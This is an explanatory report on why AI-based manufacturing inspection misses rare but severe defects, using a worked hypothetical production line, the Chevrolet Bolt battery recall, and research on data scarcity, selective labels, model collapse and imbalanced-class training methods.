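# Rare, high-impact defects that AI quality control misses

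## Rare, severe defects and what it means for an inspection system to miss them

Quality control in manufacturing means checking parts against a standard before they move to the next stage of production or to a customer. People have traditionally done this by eye or with gauges, but software that learns from examples now does some of it. An AI inspection system takes in data about a part and recommends whether to accept it, reject it or hold it for a closer look. Such a system can be right about nearly every part and still pass the few defects that do the most harm. Part of the reason is that the usual measures of performance give every defect equal weight, however much damage it does.

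### What goes in and what comes out

The data may be images, in which case a camera photographs each part and a model checks the picture for signs of a fault. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of image-based detectors, separates structural defects (damage such as cracks and pits) from logical defects (a wrong arrangement, such as a missing component). A crack is itself an abnormal feature in the image, but a model can detect the absence of something normal, such as a screw, only if it represents what belongs where.

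Other systems work from measurements. *Topography scanning as a part of process monitoring in power cable insulation* (2026), for example, describes neural networks that use scans of a cable's surface to estimate the probability of a defect, and an alarm that goes off when that probability passes a set value. In electronics, a machine measures each soldered joint on a circuit board and compares the result with limits that a test engineer has chosen.

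The model usually computes a single number from this data, such as an anomaly score, which is higher the less a part resembles known good ones. The factory picks a threshold, and the system rejects or holds any part that scores above it. With two thresholds, the system can accept parts with low scores, reject those with high scores and send those in between to a person or a further test, which is known as deferral. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) compares only detectors that give scores rather than plain verdicts, because a score lets the factory choose which kind of mistake it would rather make.

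An inspection system's recommendation is rarely final. On the circuit-board lines described in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025), an operator checks the boards that the measuring machine flags and finds that many are fine, which engineers call "false calls". A learned model placed between the machine and the operator can filter out false calls and save the operator's time. But it can also let a defective board through by mistaking it for a false call, because the operator then never checks that board.

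### Two errors and how to count them

An inspection can pass a defective part as good. If the part then moves on to the next stage or the customer, it is an escape. Or the inspection can flag a good part, which is a false reject. Each error has a rate, and the two rates have different denominators:

- miss rate (or false negative rate) = defective parts passed as good ÷ all defective parts
- false reject rate (or false positive rate) = good parts flagged ÷ all good parts

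Recall, a figure common in machine-learning papers, is one minus the miss rate.

Neither rate reflects severity, which is how much harm a defect does if it escapes, regardless of how often it occurs. Wheat and colleagues contrast a food test that misses dangerous bacteria, which could put a customer in hospital, with an inspection that misses a bubble in the paint. Severity also depends on whether another check follows. A second, more accurate check can catch defects that the first one missed, but there is no such safeguard if the product leaves the factory straight after screening.

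False rejects are harmful too, because they waste good parts and stop the line, and workers lose trust in a system that raises too many false alarms. That creates pressure to suppress alarms, and *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) warns that aggressive filtering can also suppress genuine defects. On the circuit-board lines, a missed defect is clearly worse than a false alarm. A false alarm leaves the factory where it was before it had the model, while a defective board that the model misses causes trouble in later stages of production.

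Because defects are rare, factories count them in parts per million (ppm). A related measure, defects per million opportunities (DPMO), allows for products that can go wrong in several places:

DPMO = defects ÷ (units × opportunities per unit) × 1,000,000

*Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) describes a carpet maker that started from about 20,000 defects per million opportunities (DPMO), compared with the Six Sigma target of 3.4. If automated inspection catches a fraction r of the faults that used to escape, the number of escapes falls to roughly 1 − r of its previous level. This estimate is useful to a carpet maker, but it weights all faults equally, and on some production lines certain faults are far more serious than others.

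### A line that makes a million parts

A hypothetical production line makes 1,000,000 parts. Of these, 998,980 are good, 1,000 have a minor defect, and 20 have a severe one (20 ppm). A minor defect that escapes inspection costs $50, for example for a replacement, while a severe one costs $500,000.

An inspection that passes everything is right about 998,980 parts in a million, so its accuracy is 99.898%. It is also useless.

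Suppose the factory installs a model that catches 980 of the minor defects and none of the severe ones, and rejects 0.5% of the good parts. Its recall is 980 out of 1,020, or 96.1%, which would please many engineers. The 4,995 good parts it rejects make up about five-sixths of all its rejects, and they make its accuracy lower than that of passing every part. The 20 minor defects it misses cost $1,000 in total, while the 20 severe ones cost $10 million.

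An alternative model, with the same number of false rejects, catches only 900 of the minor defects but all 20 severe ones:

| Inspection | Accuracy | Recall | Escapes | Cost of escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 99.90% | 0% | 1,020 | $10,050,000 |
| Installed model | 99.50% | 96.1% | 40 | $10,001,000 |
| Alternative model | 99.49% | 90.2% | 100 | $5,000 |

By accuracy, recall or number of escapes, the installed model beats the alternative. By cost it is about 2,000 times worse. It cuts escapes by 96% and the loss from them by less than half of one percent, a saving of 49,000 dollars. Spread over 4,995 false rejects, that saving comes to under 10 dollars apiece, so if a false reject costs the factory more than that, the line would have been better off with no inspection at all. (How to set a threshold with such costs in view is a subject of its own.)

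Researchers often prefer a measure that needs no threshold, such as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a random defective part scores higher than a random good one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect model gives 100%. It is not much help in showing whether a model misses rare, severe defects. Suppose a model scores all 1,000 minor defects above every good part and all 20 severe defects below every good part. Its AUROC is still 1,000 ÷ 1,020, or 98.0%.

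Baitieva and colleagues make a related complaint that AUROC doesn't account for which error matters more, even though a missed defect in production costs far more than a false alarm. They add a measure used in industry, which is the share of good parts a model classifies correctly when 2% of the bad parts get through. This measure is better because it fixes the miss rate first, but it still treats all bad parts alike. On the imaginary line, 2% of the 1,020 defective parts is about 20, so all the severe defects could be among the parts that get through.

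### The Chevrolet Bolt recalls

A loss of 500,000 dollars per severe escape does not seem excessive, judging by the recalls of the Chevrolet Bolt, an electric car that General Motors (GM) sold with battery cells from the Korean group LG.

In October 2020 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Bolts that had caught fire while parked and unattended. NHTSA's *On-Site Electric Vehicle Fire Investigation* describes one of the fires, which happened in Florida that month. The car was charging in its owner's garage at night, and the owner woke to the sound of an explosion and the smell of smoke. The fire had started in the battery compartment under the rear seat and spread through the car and the garage, but nobody was hurt.

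General Motors recalled 50,932 cars in November 2020 (General Motors, 2020). The full remedy followed in late April 2021. It combined a diagnostic procedure to find and replace suspect battery modules with onboard software to watch for later changes in the battery. This was in effect an inspection system for cars already on the road, and it seems to have missed at least one bad battery. According to General Motors' *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), the company learned on July 2 of a fire in a car that had already received the remedy, and eleven days later it learned of another. An examination found that the battery was the likely source of the first fire. GM could not inspect the second car, and the cause of that fire remained unknown.

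On July 21 engineers from GM and LG identified the root cause as two rare manufacturing defects in the same cell. General Motors (2021) later named them as a torn anode tab and a folded separator. The anode tab is the metal strip that connects a cell's negative electrode to the rest of the battery, and the separator is the thin film that keeps the two electrodes from touching. NHTSA, the regulator, wrote in its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2022), that the defects together would cause an internal short circuit. Routinely running the battery down and then charging it to full or nearly full appeared to make the condition worse.

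GM at first limited the new recall to cars with cells of one design from one Korean plant, because LG's data wrongly indicated that the defect was specific to them. According to General Motors' *Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination* (2021), GM heard on July 26 of a fire in a car outside the recalled group. LG was also taking apart used cells returned from the field and new cells that had never been in a car, and its results in early August indicated that cells in other Bolts could have both defects too. GM then extended the recall to all Bolts of model years 2017 to 2022. In the United States, this added 57,414 cars in the September update of General Motors' *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) and another 52,417 in General Motors' *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). The total was more than 140,000, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Battery Firms to Shoulder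 $1.2B of GM’s Bolt EV Recall* (2021).

The number of fires was small by comparison. NHTSA counted 24, with one injury and no deaths, among an estimated 86,172 cars of model years 2017 to 2020. That is roughly one car in 3,600, and the rate per cell was far lower because each battery pack contains many cells.

In October 2021, General Motors (2021) put the recall charges at 2.0 billion dollars and expected LG to cover 1.9 billion. Its accounts for 2024 show 2.6 billion accrued in total and 1.6 billion recognised as receivable in connection with the recall. GM's recall reports estimate that 1% of the cars had the defect. This estimate is probably a rough guess, because it is the same in filings from before and after the engineers found the cause. If it is right, about 1,400 cars were defective, and the 2.6 billion total comes to nearly 1.9 million dollars for each of them.

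GM spent most of that money because it could not yet tell which batteries were bad and had to treat every car as suspect. By September 2023, it had narrowed the remedy for the newer cars. Those with modules that GM had determined might be defective would get a new battery pack, and the rest would get diagnostic software. Two years later, NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 21V650* (2025) listed 50,120 of those 52,414 cars as remedied.

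GM and NHTSA trace the fires to how LG made the cells. Their accounts do not describe how LG inspected the cells or suggest that it used AI to do so. Any inspector, human or machine, would have had much the same difficulty finding a very rare coincidence of two faults inside a sealed cell.

### Three kinds of miss

Severe defects get past an inspection for different reasons, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

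Some defects are known but rare. Engineers have a name for them and perhaps a few photographs, but the model was trained on too few examples to recognise the next one. At 20 ppm, the imaginary line produces two parts with severe defects in every 100,000, so even a large training set contains almost none. The model may give such a part a raised score and still pass it if the factory chose the threshold with minor defects and false rejects in mind.

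A kind of defect that nobody has recorded is harder to catch. Engineers have no examples to label, and they cannot make seeded defects, meaning deliberate ones for training or testing, because they do not know what to make. Wheat and colleagues treat searching for known types of defect and searching for any defect at all as separate problems, and they assume that a factory will not have examples of everything it wants to catch. That assumption seems right, since most recent collections of test images contain four or five types of defect, as Baitieva and colleagues point out, while a real product can have more than 20. One response is a one-class method, a detector that learns only from good parts and flags whatever differs from them. This works only if the difference shows up in the data, and a camera pointed at the outside of a casting will not reveal a hole in the middle of it.

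Some severe defects are combinations of features that are each harmless alone. Suppose two such features occur independently on the imaginary line, each in about 0.45% of parts, or 4,500 per million. Nearly all of those parts are fine, but about 20 per million have both features (0.0045 × 0.0045), and those 20 are the severe defects. An inspection that checks each feature against its own limit will pass all 20, because each limit allows a feature that is usually harmless. In some logical defects, too, every component in the picture looks normal and only the arrangement is wrong.

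The Bolt cells nearly fit this third case. A torn tab and a folded separator are each defects, and a strict inspection could have rejected a cell for either one, but GM and NHTSA blamed the fires on the two together.

A defect can also move from one kind of miss to another as people learn about it. Until July 2021, GM was looking for a cause that nobody had described. Once the engineers described it, it became a known but rare defect, and LG could open cells and look for it. Within weeks, LG had evidence of the defect in cells that GM's recall had left out.

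## Why training data contain so few of the defects that matter most

An engineer who wants a model to recognise severe defects needs examples of them, but a random sample of parts will usually contain none. On the imaginary line, 20 parts in a million have a severe defect, each costing half a million dollars. A random sample of 10,000 parts therefore contains 0.2 severe defects on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99998^10,000, or about 82%. The same sample will contain about ten minor defects.

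The number of severe defects in a sample grows slowly with its size. The engineer has to inspect about 150,000 parts for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and finding ten takes half a million parts on average. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the sample comes from the whole output of the line and that somebody recognises every severe defect in it.

### Good processes and earlier checks

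Defects are scarce mainly because factories work hard to prevent them. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues make this point in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026), about a Philips line that prints on electric shaver bodies. To train a program that generates artificial defects, they had 50 real images: 30 of interrupted print, 10 of fingerprints and 10 of smudges. They tested the finished classifier on eight real images per type because they had too few smudge images to use more. These faults are cosmetic, and faults that could injure someone should be even rarer.

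Even a huge dataset may contain few examples of a rare defect. The largest set of product-quality data that Wheat and colleagues list comes from a Bosch production line and covers 1,183,747 parts, of which 0.6%, or about 7,100, failed. A defect that occurs at 20 ppm would account for only about 24 of those failures. Researchers also typically group all faults into a single class, so the labels don't distinguish those 24 from the rest.

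The number of severe defects in the data also depends on where on the line the data are collected. Each check removes some defective parts before the next stage, which is why Wheat and colleagues call the end of the line one of the hardest places to collect examples. Suppose the 20 severe defects on the imaginary line remain after an earlier check removed 180 others. A sample of 10,000 parts taken before that check would contain two severe defects on average, and would have only a 14% chance of containing none.

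This is a good reason to collect data as close as possible to the stage that causes the defect. Engineers can't always do so, because some tests work only on a finished product, and sometimes nobody knows which stage causes the defect. Also, the 180 parts removed by the earlier check had defects it could detect, while the 20 that got through are probably harder to spot. A model trained on upstream data would therefore learn mostly from the easier cases.

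### Tests that label only a few parts

Some defects are invisible until somebody cuts the part open. LG had to take battery cells apart to look for the torn tabs and folded separators behind the Bolt fires, and a factory can't sell a cell it has taken apart. Other tests leave the part intact but need skilled staff or special equipment, so factories run them on a small share of their output.

If the imaginary factory cuts open 500 parts in every million, it will find 0.01 severe defects on average, and 99 out of 100 samples of 500 will contain none. Finding none is almost no evidence that the line is free of severe defects. It does add 500 reliable examples of good parts to the training data, but the data already had plenty of those.

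### Nobody checks the parts that pass

A subtler problem arises when an earlier decision determines which parts anybody examines. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018). In the standard example, a bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan (*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, 2020). A factory usually learns about the parts it rejects instead, because staff examine those while the accepted ones leave the building. If the inspection misses a defect, the factory records the part as good, although no staff member has examined it.

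In two circuit-board datasets, people judged only the items that an inspection machine had flagged. The dataset in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* therefore has just two labels, "false call" and "defect", and about 99% of the entries are false calls. A model trained on it can learn to sort flagged boards, but it can't learn anything about the defects that the machine passed. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) uses public data on nearly six million soldered pins, but only the pins that the optical inspection had found defective have human verdicts. Treating all the other pins as good assumes that the inspection missed no defects.

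If staff on the imaginary production line examine only the parts that the installed model flags, the factory's records will show 980 minor defects and list the 20 parts with severe defects as good. A new model trained on those records will learn to classify severe defects as acceptable.

Testing against the same records won't reveal the mistake. The installed model caught every defect on file, so its recall appears to be 100% instead of 96.1%. The alternative model, which catches all 20 severe defects but only 900 of the minor ones, would appear to have a recall of at most 92%, and the severe defects it caught would look like false rejects.

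Statistical corrections offer limited help. The usual correction for a biased sample gives extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, but it can't help if there are no such cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers by assuming, among other things, that every kind of case has some chance of being labelled. A fixed threshold breaks that assumption because parts that score below it have no chance of being labelled.

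A more promising approach is to use differences between decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies cases assigned to different people more or less at random, so a case that one person leaves unlabelled might have received a label from another. A factory with two inspection stations could give them different settings and divide the parts between them at random. This would help with defects that only one station would flag, but not with those that both would pass. To find those, the factory has to re-examine some accepted parts or wait for customers to complain, which is roughly how General Motors learned about the defects in the Bolt.

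### Deleting the odd ones and hiding the rest

Even when a severe defect makes it into the data, analysts may remove it before training a model. They often delete extreme readings because a broken sensor or a typing mistake can produce absurd values, but a severe defect can produce them too.

Suppose the imaginary factory measures each part and deletes every reading more than three standard deviations from the average. If the readings of ordinary parts follow a bell curve, the rule deletes about 2,700 of them per million. If the severe defects all give extreme readings, it deletes those 20 as well. One in every 136 deleted readings then comes from a severe defect, compared with one in 50,000 on the line as a whole.

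Cleaning image data can have a similar effect. *ISP-AD* (Krassnig and Gruber, 2025) describes a dataset from a factory that prints decorative foils for cars. Before any pictures were taken, a quality engineer sorted the samples and excluded borderline parts. A second expert later removed image patches that showed contamination or overlooked defects from one of the training sets and from the test data. This was sensible, since the training set was for methods that learn only from good parts. Without screening, defects can remain among the good parts. In another training set, which nobody had screened, Krassnig and Gruber inspected 500 supposedly faultless patches and estimated that 2–5% contained defects. It is better to move the odd cases into a separate file and have somebody look at them than to delete them or leave them among the good parts.

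Baitieva and colleagues name commercial sensitivity as one reason images of real defects are so hard to get. Krassnig and Gruber published theirs, but compliance rules restricted them to a single product design and kept them from listing the exact settings of their defect generator. None of the four earlier studies of false calls reviewed in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* came with public data.

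Keeping defect data secret does the most harm where defects are rarest. If ten factories each made 100,000 parts like those on the imaginary line, each would have about two severe defects, which is hardly enough to train a model. If they shared their data, they would have about 20 to train on.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

A factory can't count the kinds of defect it has never seen, but it can estimate how often it will meet one. The method goes back to Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is:

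chance that the next defect is of an unrecorded kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ defects recorded

Suppose engineers have recorded 200 defects, and 12 kinds have appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next defect will be of a new kind is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%.

This works because each of the 200 defects can be treated as if it had arrived last. For 12 of them, the other 199 records contain nothing of the same kind, so each of those 12 would have been new. If the next defect comes from the same source as the others, the chance that it is of a new kind should also be about 12 in 200.

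*STADS* (2018), which applies the estimate to software bugs, also uses its inverse. The inverse of 6% is about 17, so the factory can expect to record about 17 more defects before it finds a new kind. At 1,020 defects per million parts, that is one new kind in roughly the next 16,000 parts.

A single example is rarely enough to train a model, so it is also useful to know the chance that the next defect will be of a kind recorded only once. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives the general formula. The chance that the next defect belongs to a kind seen exactly k times is (k + 1) × (number of kinds seen k + 1 times) ÷ (defects recorded). If eight kinds have each turned up twice among 200 recorded defects, the chance that the next defect belongs to a kind seen once is 2 × 8 ÷ 200, or 8%. Adding the 6% chance of a kind not yet recorded gives a 14% chance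 that the next defect is of a kind with at most one example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea in a similar way to estimate how much of a deployed model's input will have less than some minimum level of support in its data.

The estimate rests on assumptions that a factory can easily violate:

- **Independent defects.** A chipped tool may produce 30 identical scratches in a row, which tell the engineers about one event and not 30.
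- **An unchanged process.** *A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Defect Classification and Inspection* (2022) deals with production in which new types of defect appear in later batches. The old records can't account for a type that a new supplier or machine introduces.
- **Consistent sorting.** If one engineer files every scratch under "scratch" and another distinguishes six sorts, they will count different numbers of kinds seen once.
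- **Defects that the inspection can detect.** If the installed model did the recording, the 200 defects include no severe ones, and the 6% leaves them out as well.

Even if all of this holds, 200 defects is a small sample. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case expected squared error of the estimate between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, where n is the number of defects. For 200 defects, that means a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate. On average, the estimate errs by being too high, which is safer than being too low. In the simulated bug populations of *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026), its average was never below the true unseen share, though any single estimate can be.

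The 6% is therefore best read as a sign that the collection is incomplete. It also depends only on how common the missing kinds of defect are, so a defect that sets cars on fire adds no more to it than an equally rare blemish.

### What public datasets leave out

Researchers without access to a factory rely on public datasets, which give a misleading picture of the defects a factory has to catch. Most recent datasets include only four or five types of defect, compared with 20 or more on a real product. The datasets are also misleading because of where their defects come from.

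Krassnig and Gruber list ten earlier datasets that, by their figures, contain about 78,000 defective images. People made the defects by hand in about 55,000 of these images, and computers generated them in another 19,600. Only about 3,300, or 4%, show defects from real production. Krassnig and Gruber's own dataset adds 711 real defective patches and 245,664 artificial ones.

People who damage parts in a laboratory can make only the defects they think of and have the tools for. Software has limits too. The program that made Krassnig and Gruber's artificial defects did not imitate some real types well, such as the strokes left by a printing blade. It also discarded any defects below a set level of visibility, so it filtered out the faintest ones, which an inspector is most likely to miss.

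The proportion of defects is also unrealistic. In MVTec, the best-known dataset of this sort, 1,258 of the 5,354 images (23%) show defects. On the imaginary production line, 0.1% of items are defective and 0.002% have severe defects.

Real defects don't automatically make a dataset better, however. Baitieva and colleagues point out that some real-world datasets show only a few defective objects, photographed from several sides, and may be less useful than hundreds of defects made in a laboratory. That seems fair, since variety matters as well as authenticity. Public datasets have too little of either for rare, severe defects.

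### Generated data and the loss of rare cases

A factory that lacks images of real defects can generate artificial ones, as the team at the Philips line did. Generating them once from real photographs is fairly safe in one respect, because the originals are still available. A different problem appears when the training data for each new generator include images made by the previous one.

When AI models are trained on data generated by earlier models, rare cases, the "tails" of the distribution, disappear first. Later the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

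Sampling alone is enough to cause this. If an event is rarer than one in M, a sample of M cases contains it less than once on average. If the sample contains none, a model that copies the sample's frequencies will never produce one, and neither will later models trained the same way on its output. On the imaginary line, a sample of 10,000 parts has an 82% chance of containing no severe defects. If a perfect copying model fitted to that sample generates 10,000 artificial parts, the chance that these contain none is 88%. Repeating the process with each new sample raises the chance to 94% by the fifth.

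Keeping real data in the training set can limit the damage from training models on their own output. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on its own output, its performance deteriorated, but including a random 10% of the original data in each round left only minor damage. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested two approaches: replacing the old data in each round, and keeping all of it while adding new data. Replacing the data led to collapse in models of text, molecules and faces. Keeping it stopped error from growing in the text and molecule models and greatly slowed its growth in the face models.

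The face-generation case is the most relevant here and the least reassuring. Even with accumulated data, the models kept generating both men and women but apparently stopped generating glasses and accessories. A small crack in a large casting is more like the glasses, so models may stop generating it too.

Other results on mixing real and synthetic data seem to conflict. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a generator of the type used for images, trained on simple simulated data, remained stable when 90% of the data in each round were fresh and real. But *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Neither result settles what happens to a defect that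 occurs at 20 ppm.

Counting rare cases may not reveal the damage done by training generators on their own output. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained generators on small images of clothing, with T-shirts as the common class and bags as the rare one, at 20%. In one experiment, each round used 128 images, of which 72 were new real images and the rest were generated images with added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A factory that only counted the generated images labelled as cracks could miss a similar decline in typical cracks.

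More real images reduced the risk. Without the added noise, the share of typical bags fell below half its original level in 42% of runs that used eight fresh real images per round, and in 9% of runs that used 72.

But a defect at 20 ppm is far rarer than a bag at 20%, and fresh data can restore only what they contain. If 10% of a 10,000-part training set consists of fresh parts from the imaginary line, there is a 98% chance that none of those parts has a severe defect. If 90% are fresh, the chance is still 84%. Keeping a random 10% of the original data has the same weakness, because a lone photograph of a severe defect would be left out of nine rounds in ten. A factory that has such a photograph should deliberately include it in every round.

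## Training a classifier on a handful of real or artificial defects

Suppose the factory has photographs of all 20 severe defects from the imaginary line, labels them correctly and includes them in every round of training. A classifier trained on the full million parts can still miss them, because standard training minimizes the average error across all parts.

### How rare defects get lost in the average

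A classifier gives each part a probability of belonging to each class, such as "good" or "severe defect". Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss, which measures how wrong those probabilities are. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

average loss = (1 ÷ N) × sum over all parts of −ln(p)

N is the number of parts, and p is the probability the model assigns to a part's correct class. A part adds nothing to the loss if p is 1, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01.

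Before training, the model might give every part a p of 0.5. All parts then contribute equally to the loss, and the 20 severe defects account for 0.002% of it. Their share grows as the model improves on the easy parts, but it stays small. If p reaches 0.99 for every other part and is only 0.01 for the severe defects, each severe defect adds about 458 times as much loss as an ordinary part, yet together they make up only 0.9% of the total. Classifying all 20 perfectly would lower the total loss by 92, which is less than the reduction of 101 from raising p from 0.99 to 0.9901 on the other parts.

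The model also trains on small batches. With 128 parts in a batch, only about one batch in 390 contains a severe defect, and the hundreds of updates between those batches can undo what the model learned from the defect.

### Class weights and resampling

The simplest remedy is to multiply each part's loss by a weight for its class. A common choice makes the weight inversely proportional to how often the class occurs:

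weight of class c = N ÷ (number of classes × number of parts in class c)

With two classes, "severe defect" and "everything else", the weights are 25,000 and about 0.5. One severe defect then counts as much as 50,000 other parts. An engineer can also base the weights on harm. On this line, a severe defect would then count 10,000 times as much as a minor one.

Resampling has much the same effect. Oversampling repeats the rare parts in the training data, and undersampling removes some of the common ones. To make severe defects half of the training data, the factory would have to repeat each of its 20 photographs about 50,000 times. Or it could keep just 20 of the other parts, which would discard nearly all its information about how good parts vary.

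Neither method can help with a class that has no examples. The formula divides by zero, and any other weight would have no loss to multiply.

If a class has only five examples, a large neural network can memorise them, perhaps by picking up on a speck of dust on the lens or the lighting that day. The loss on those images then falls so close to zero that it stays very small even when multiplied by 25,000, and the weight stops pushing the model towards a rule that would recognise a sixth crack. Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes. If one of the five images actually shows a good part, the weight strongly pushes the model to reject parts like it.

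### Focal loss

Class weights treat all the parts in a class alike, including the thousands that the model already gets right. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) proposed a loss that shrinks the contribution of easy cases instead. *Focal Loss Dense Detector for Vehicle Surveillance* (2018) gives the formula as:

focal loss = −α × (1 − p)^γ × ln(p)

α is an ordinary class weight, and γ (gamma) controls how sharply the loss discounts easy cases. With γ = 2, a case predicted at 0.9 keeps 1% of its weight, because (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. A case predicted at 0.5 keeps 25%, and one predicted at 0.01 keeps 98%.

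On the imaginary line, focal loss raises the severe defects' share of the loss from 0.9% to 98.9%, even without class weights, if p is 0.99 for ordinary parts and 0.01 for severe defects. But this assumes every ordinary part is easy. If glare makes 1% of the good parts look doubtful, and the model gives them a p of 0.5, those roughly 10,000 parts make up most of the loss and the severe defects' share falls to about 5%. Focal loss gives hard cases more weight, and a hard case may be a shiny good part or a mislabelled part.

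A high γ can also slow training sharply. *Automated Focal Loss for Image based Object Detection* (2019) explains that a setting such as γ = 5 discounts every case the model gets roughly right, so the updates become very small as fewer cases remain badly wrong. The paper lowers γ towards zero as the model improves, which speeds up training but gives the model no new information about what a severe defect looks like.

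### Logit adjustment and training for the worst group

Logit adjustment corrects for the fact that a model learns how common each class is and becomes reluctant to predict a rare one. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class before turning the scores into probabilities. The adjustment subtracts a term for how common the class was in training:

adjusted score of class c = score of class c − τ × ln(share of class c)

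With τ (tau) at 1, this divides each class's predicted probability by the class's frequency. Severe defects make up 0.00002 of the line's output, and the natural logarithm of that is −10.8, so their score rises by 10.8. A part that the model gave a 0.1% chance of having a severe defect now gets 98%, because 0.1% is 50 times the usual rate.

Only about one in 1,000 such parts would have a severe defect, so whether to reject them depends on what a false reject costs. With two classes, adjusting the scores after training is the same as moving the threshold, so the order of the parts doesn't change. A severely defective part that scored below most good parts still does. Another version builds the correction into training, which can change the order, but it still needs examples to learn from.

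Worst-group training drops the overall average altogether. It sorts the parts into groups and adjusts the model to lower the highest group average:

minimise the largest of (average loss in group 1, average loss in group 2, ...)

A classifier can be trained to prioritise whichever group of examples has the highest average loss. If good parts and minor defects have an average loss of 0.01 and severe defects have 4.6, training concentrates on the severe defects, whether there are 20 of them or 20,000. But somebody has to define the groups beforehand, and a group with no examples has no loss to measure, so it is never prioritised. The group with the highest loss also may not be the one that does the most harm. And if the model memorises its 20 severe examples, their training loss falls to almost zero and training shifts to another group, even though the model might still miss the next severe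 defect.

### How many faulty examples are enough

If a factory has very few faulty parts, it may do better to leave them out of training and use a one-class method, which learns only from good parts. Wheat and colleagues compared 14 detectors to find out when it becomes worth using the faulty parts. Six detectors learned only from good parts, four were supervised and learned from labelled good and faulty parts, and four were "semi-supervised" and combined the two approaches.

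Each simulated part had either two or ten measurements. In the two-measurement version, the good parts formed three clusters in a row and the faulty parts formed a ring around the middle one. The groups overlapped, so no detector could separate them perfectly. Training sets contained 1,000 to 10,000 parts, of which 0.05% to 20% were faulty. Each test used about 40,000 new parts, half of them faulty.

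In the main experiment, 0.5% of the training parts were faulty. The table gives the AUROC range covering the middle 95% of runs for three of the detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector learns only from good parts and scores a new part by its distance from them. The support vector machine (SVM) is supervised and uses balanced class weights. XGBOD is semi-supervised and feeds the scores of several unsupervised detectors into a classifier.

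| Faulty parts in training | About 5 | About 10 | About 25 | About 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, 2 measurements | 97.4–98.4% | 97.9–98.5% | 98.0–98.5% | 98.1–98.5% |
| Weighted SVM, 2 measurements | 15.5–94.8% | 50.0–98.5% | 93.6–98.7% | 97.6–98.7% |
| Nearest neighbour, 10 measurements | 95.4–97.5% | 96.5–97.5% | 96.8–97.4% | 96.9–97.4% |
| XGBOD, 10 measurements | 87.0–96.3% | 88.5–97.1% | 94.7–97.7% | 96.7–98.1% |

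When trained on about five faulty parts, the weighted SVM sometimes did far worse than guessing, despite its class weights. With about 50, it did slightly better than the nearest-neighbour detector.

Wheat and colleagues then varied the number of faulty parts separately from the size of the training set. With 20 or fewer faulty parts, detectors that learned only from good parts were always the best. With two measurements, supervised detectors became the best at between 25 and 50 faulty parts, depending on the size of the training set. With ten measurements, semi-supervised detectors became the best at 40 faulty parts. Adding more good parts rarely made a statistically significant difference.

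The experiment also shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many faulty parts. Wheat and colleagues knew the exact probabilities behind their data, so they could build an ideal detector to compare the others with. Its AUROC was 99% in both versions of the problem. But with the threshold set to reject 1% of good parts, it missed 7.4% of faulty parts in the version with two measurements and 15% in the version with ten. If severe defects on the imaginary line were as hard to detect as the ten-measurement faults, even an ideal detector would miss about three of the 20 at that threshold. Wheat and colleagues report the real detectors' miss rates only in graphs, which show two of the detectors getting closer to the ideal as the training set grows.

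Choosing among detectors is risky when faulty parts are so scarce. Wheat and colleagues split each training set into five and tested on one fifth at a time, so a set with five faulty parts had only one to test on in each round. With two measurements and 1,000 training parts, the AUROC of the detector that did best in these tests could fall by up to 47.6 percentage points on new data.

On the imaginary line, the factory would have to make 2.5 million parts on average to collect 50 severe defects. It would collect 50 defects of any kind in about 49,000 parts, but only one of them would be severe. That would be enough data to train a supervised classifier for minor defects but not for severe ones, which an engineer who pooled all the defects could overlook.

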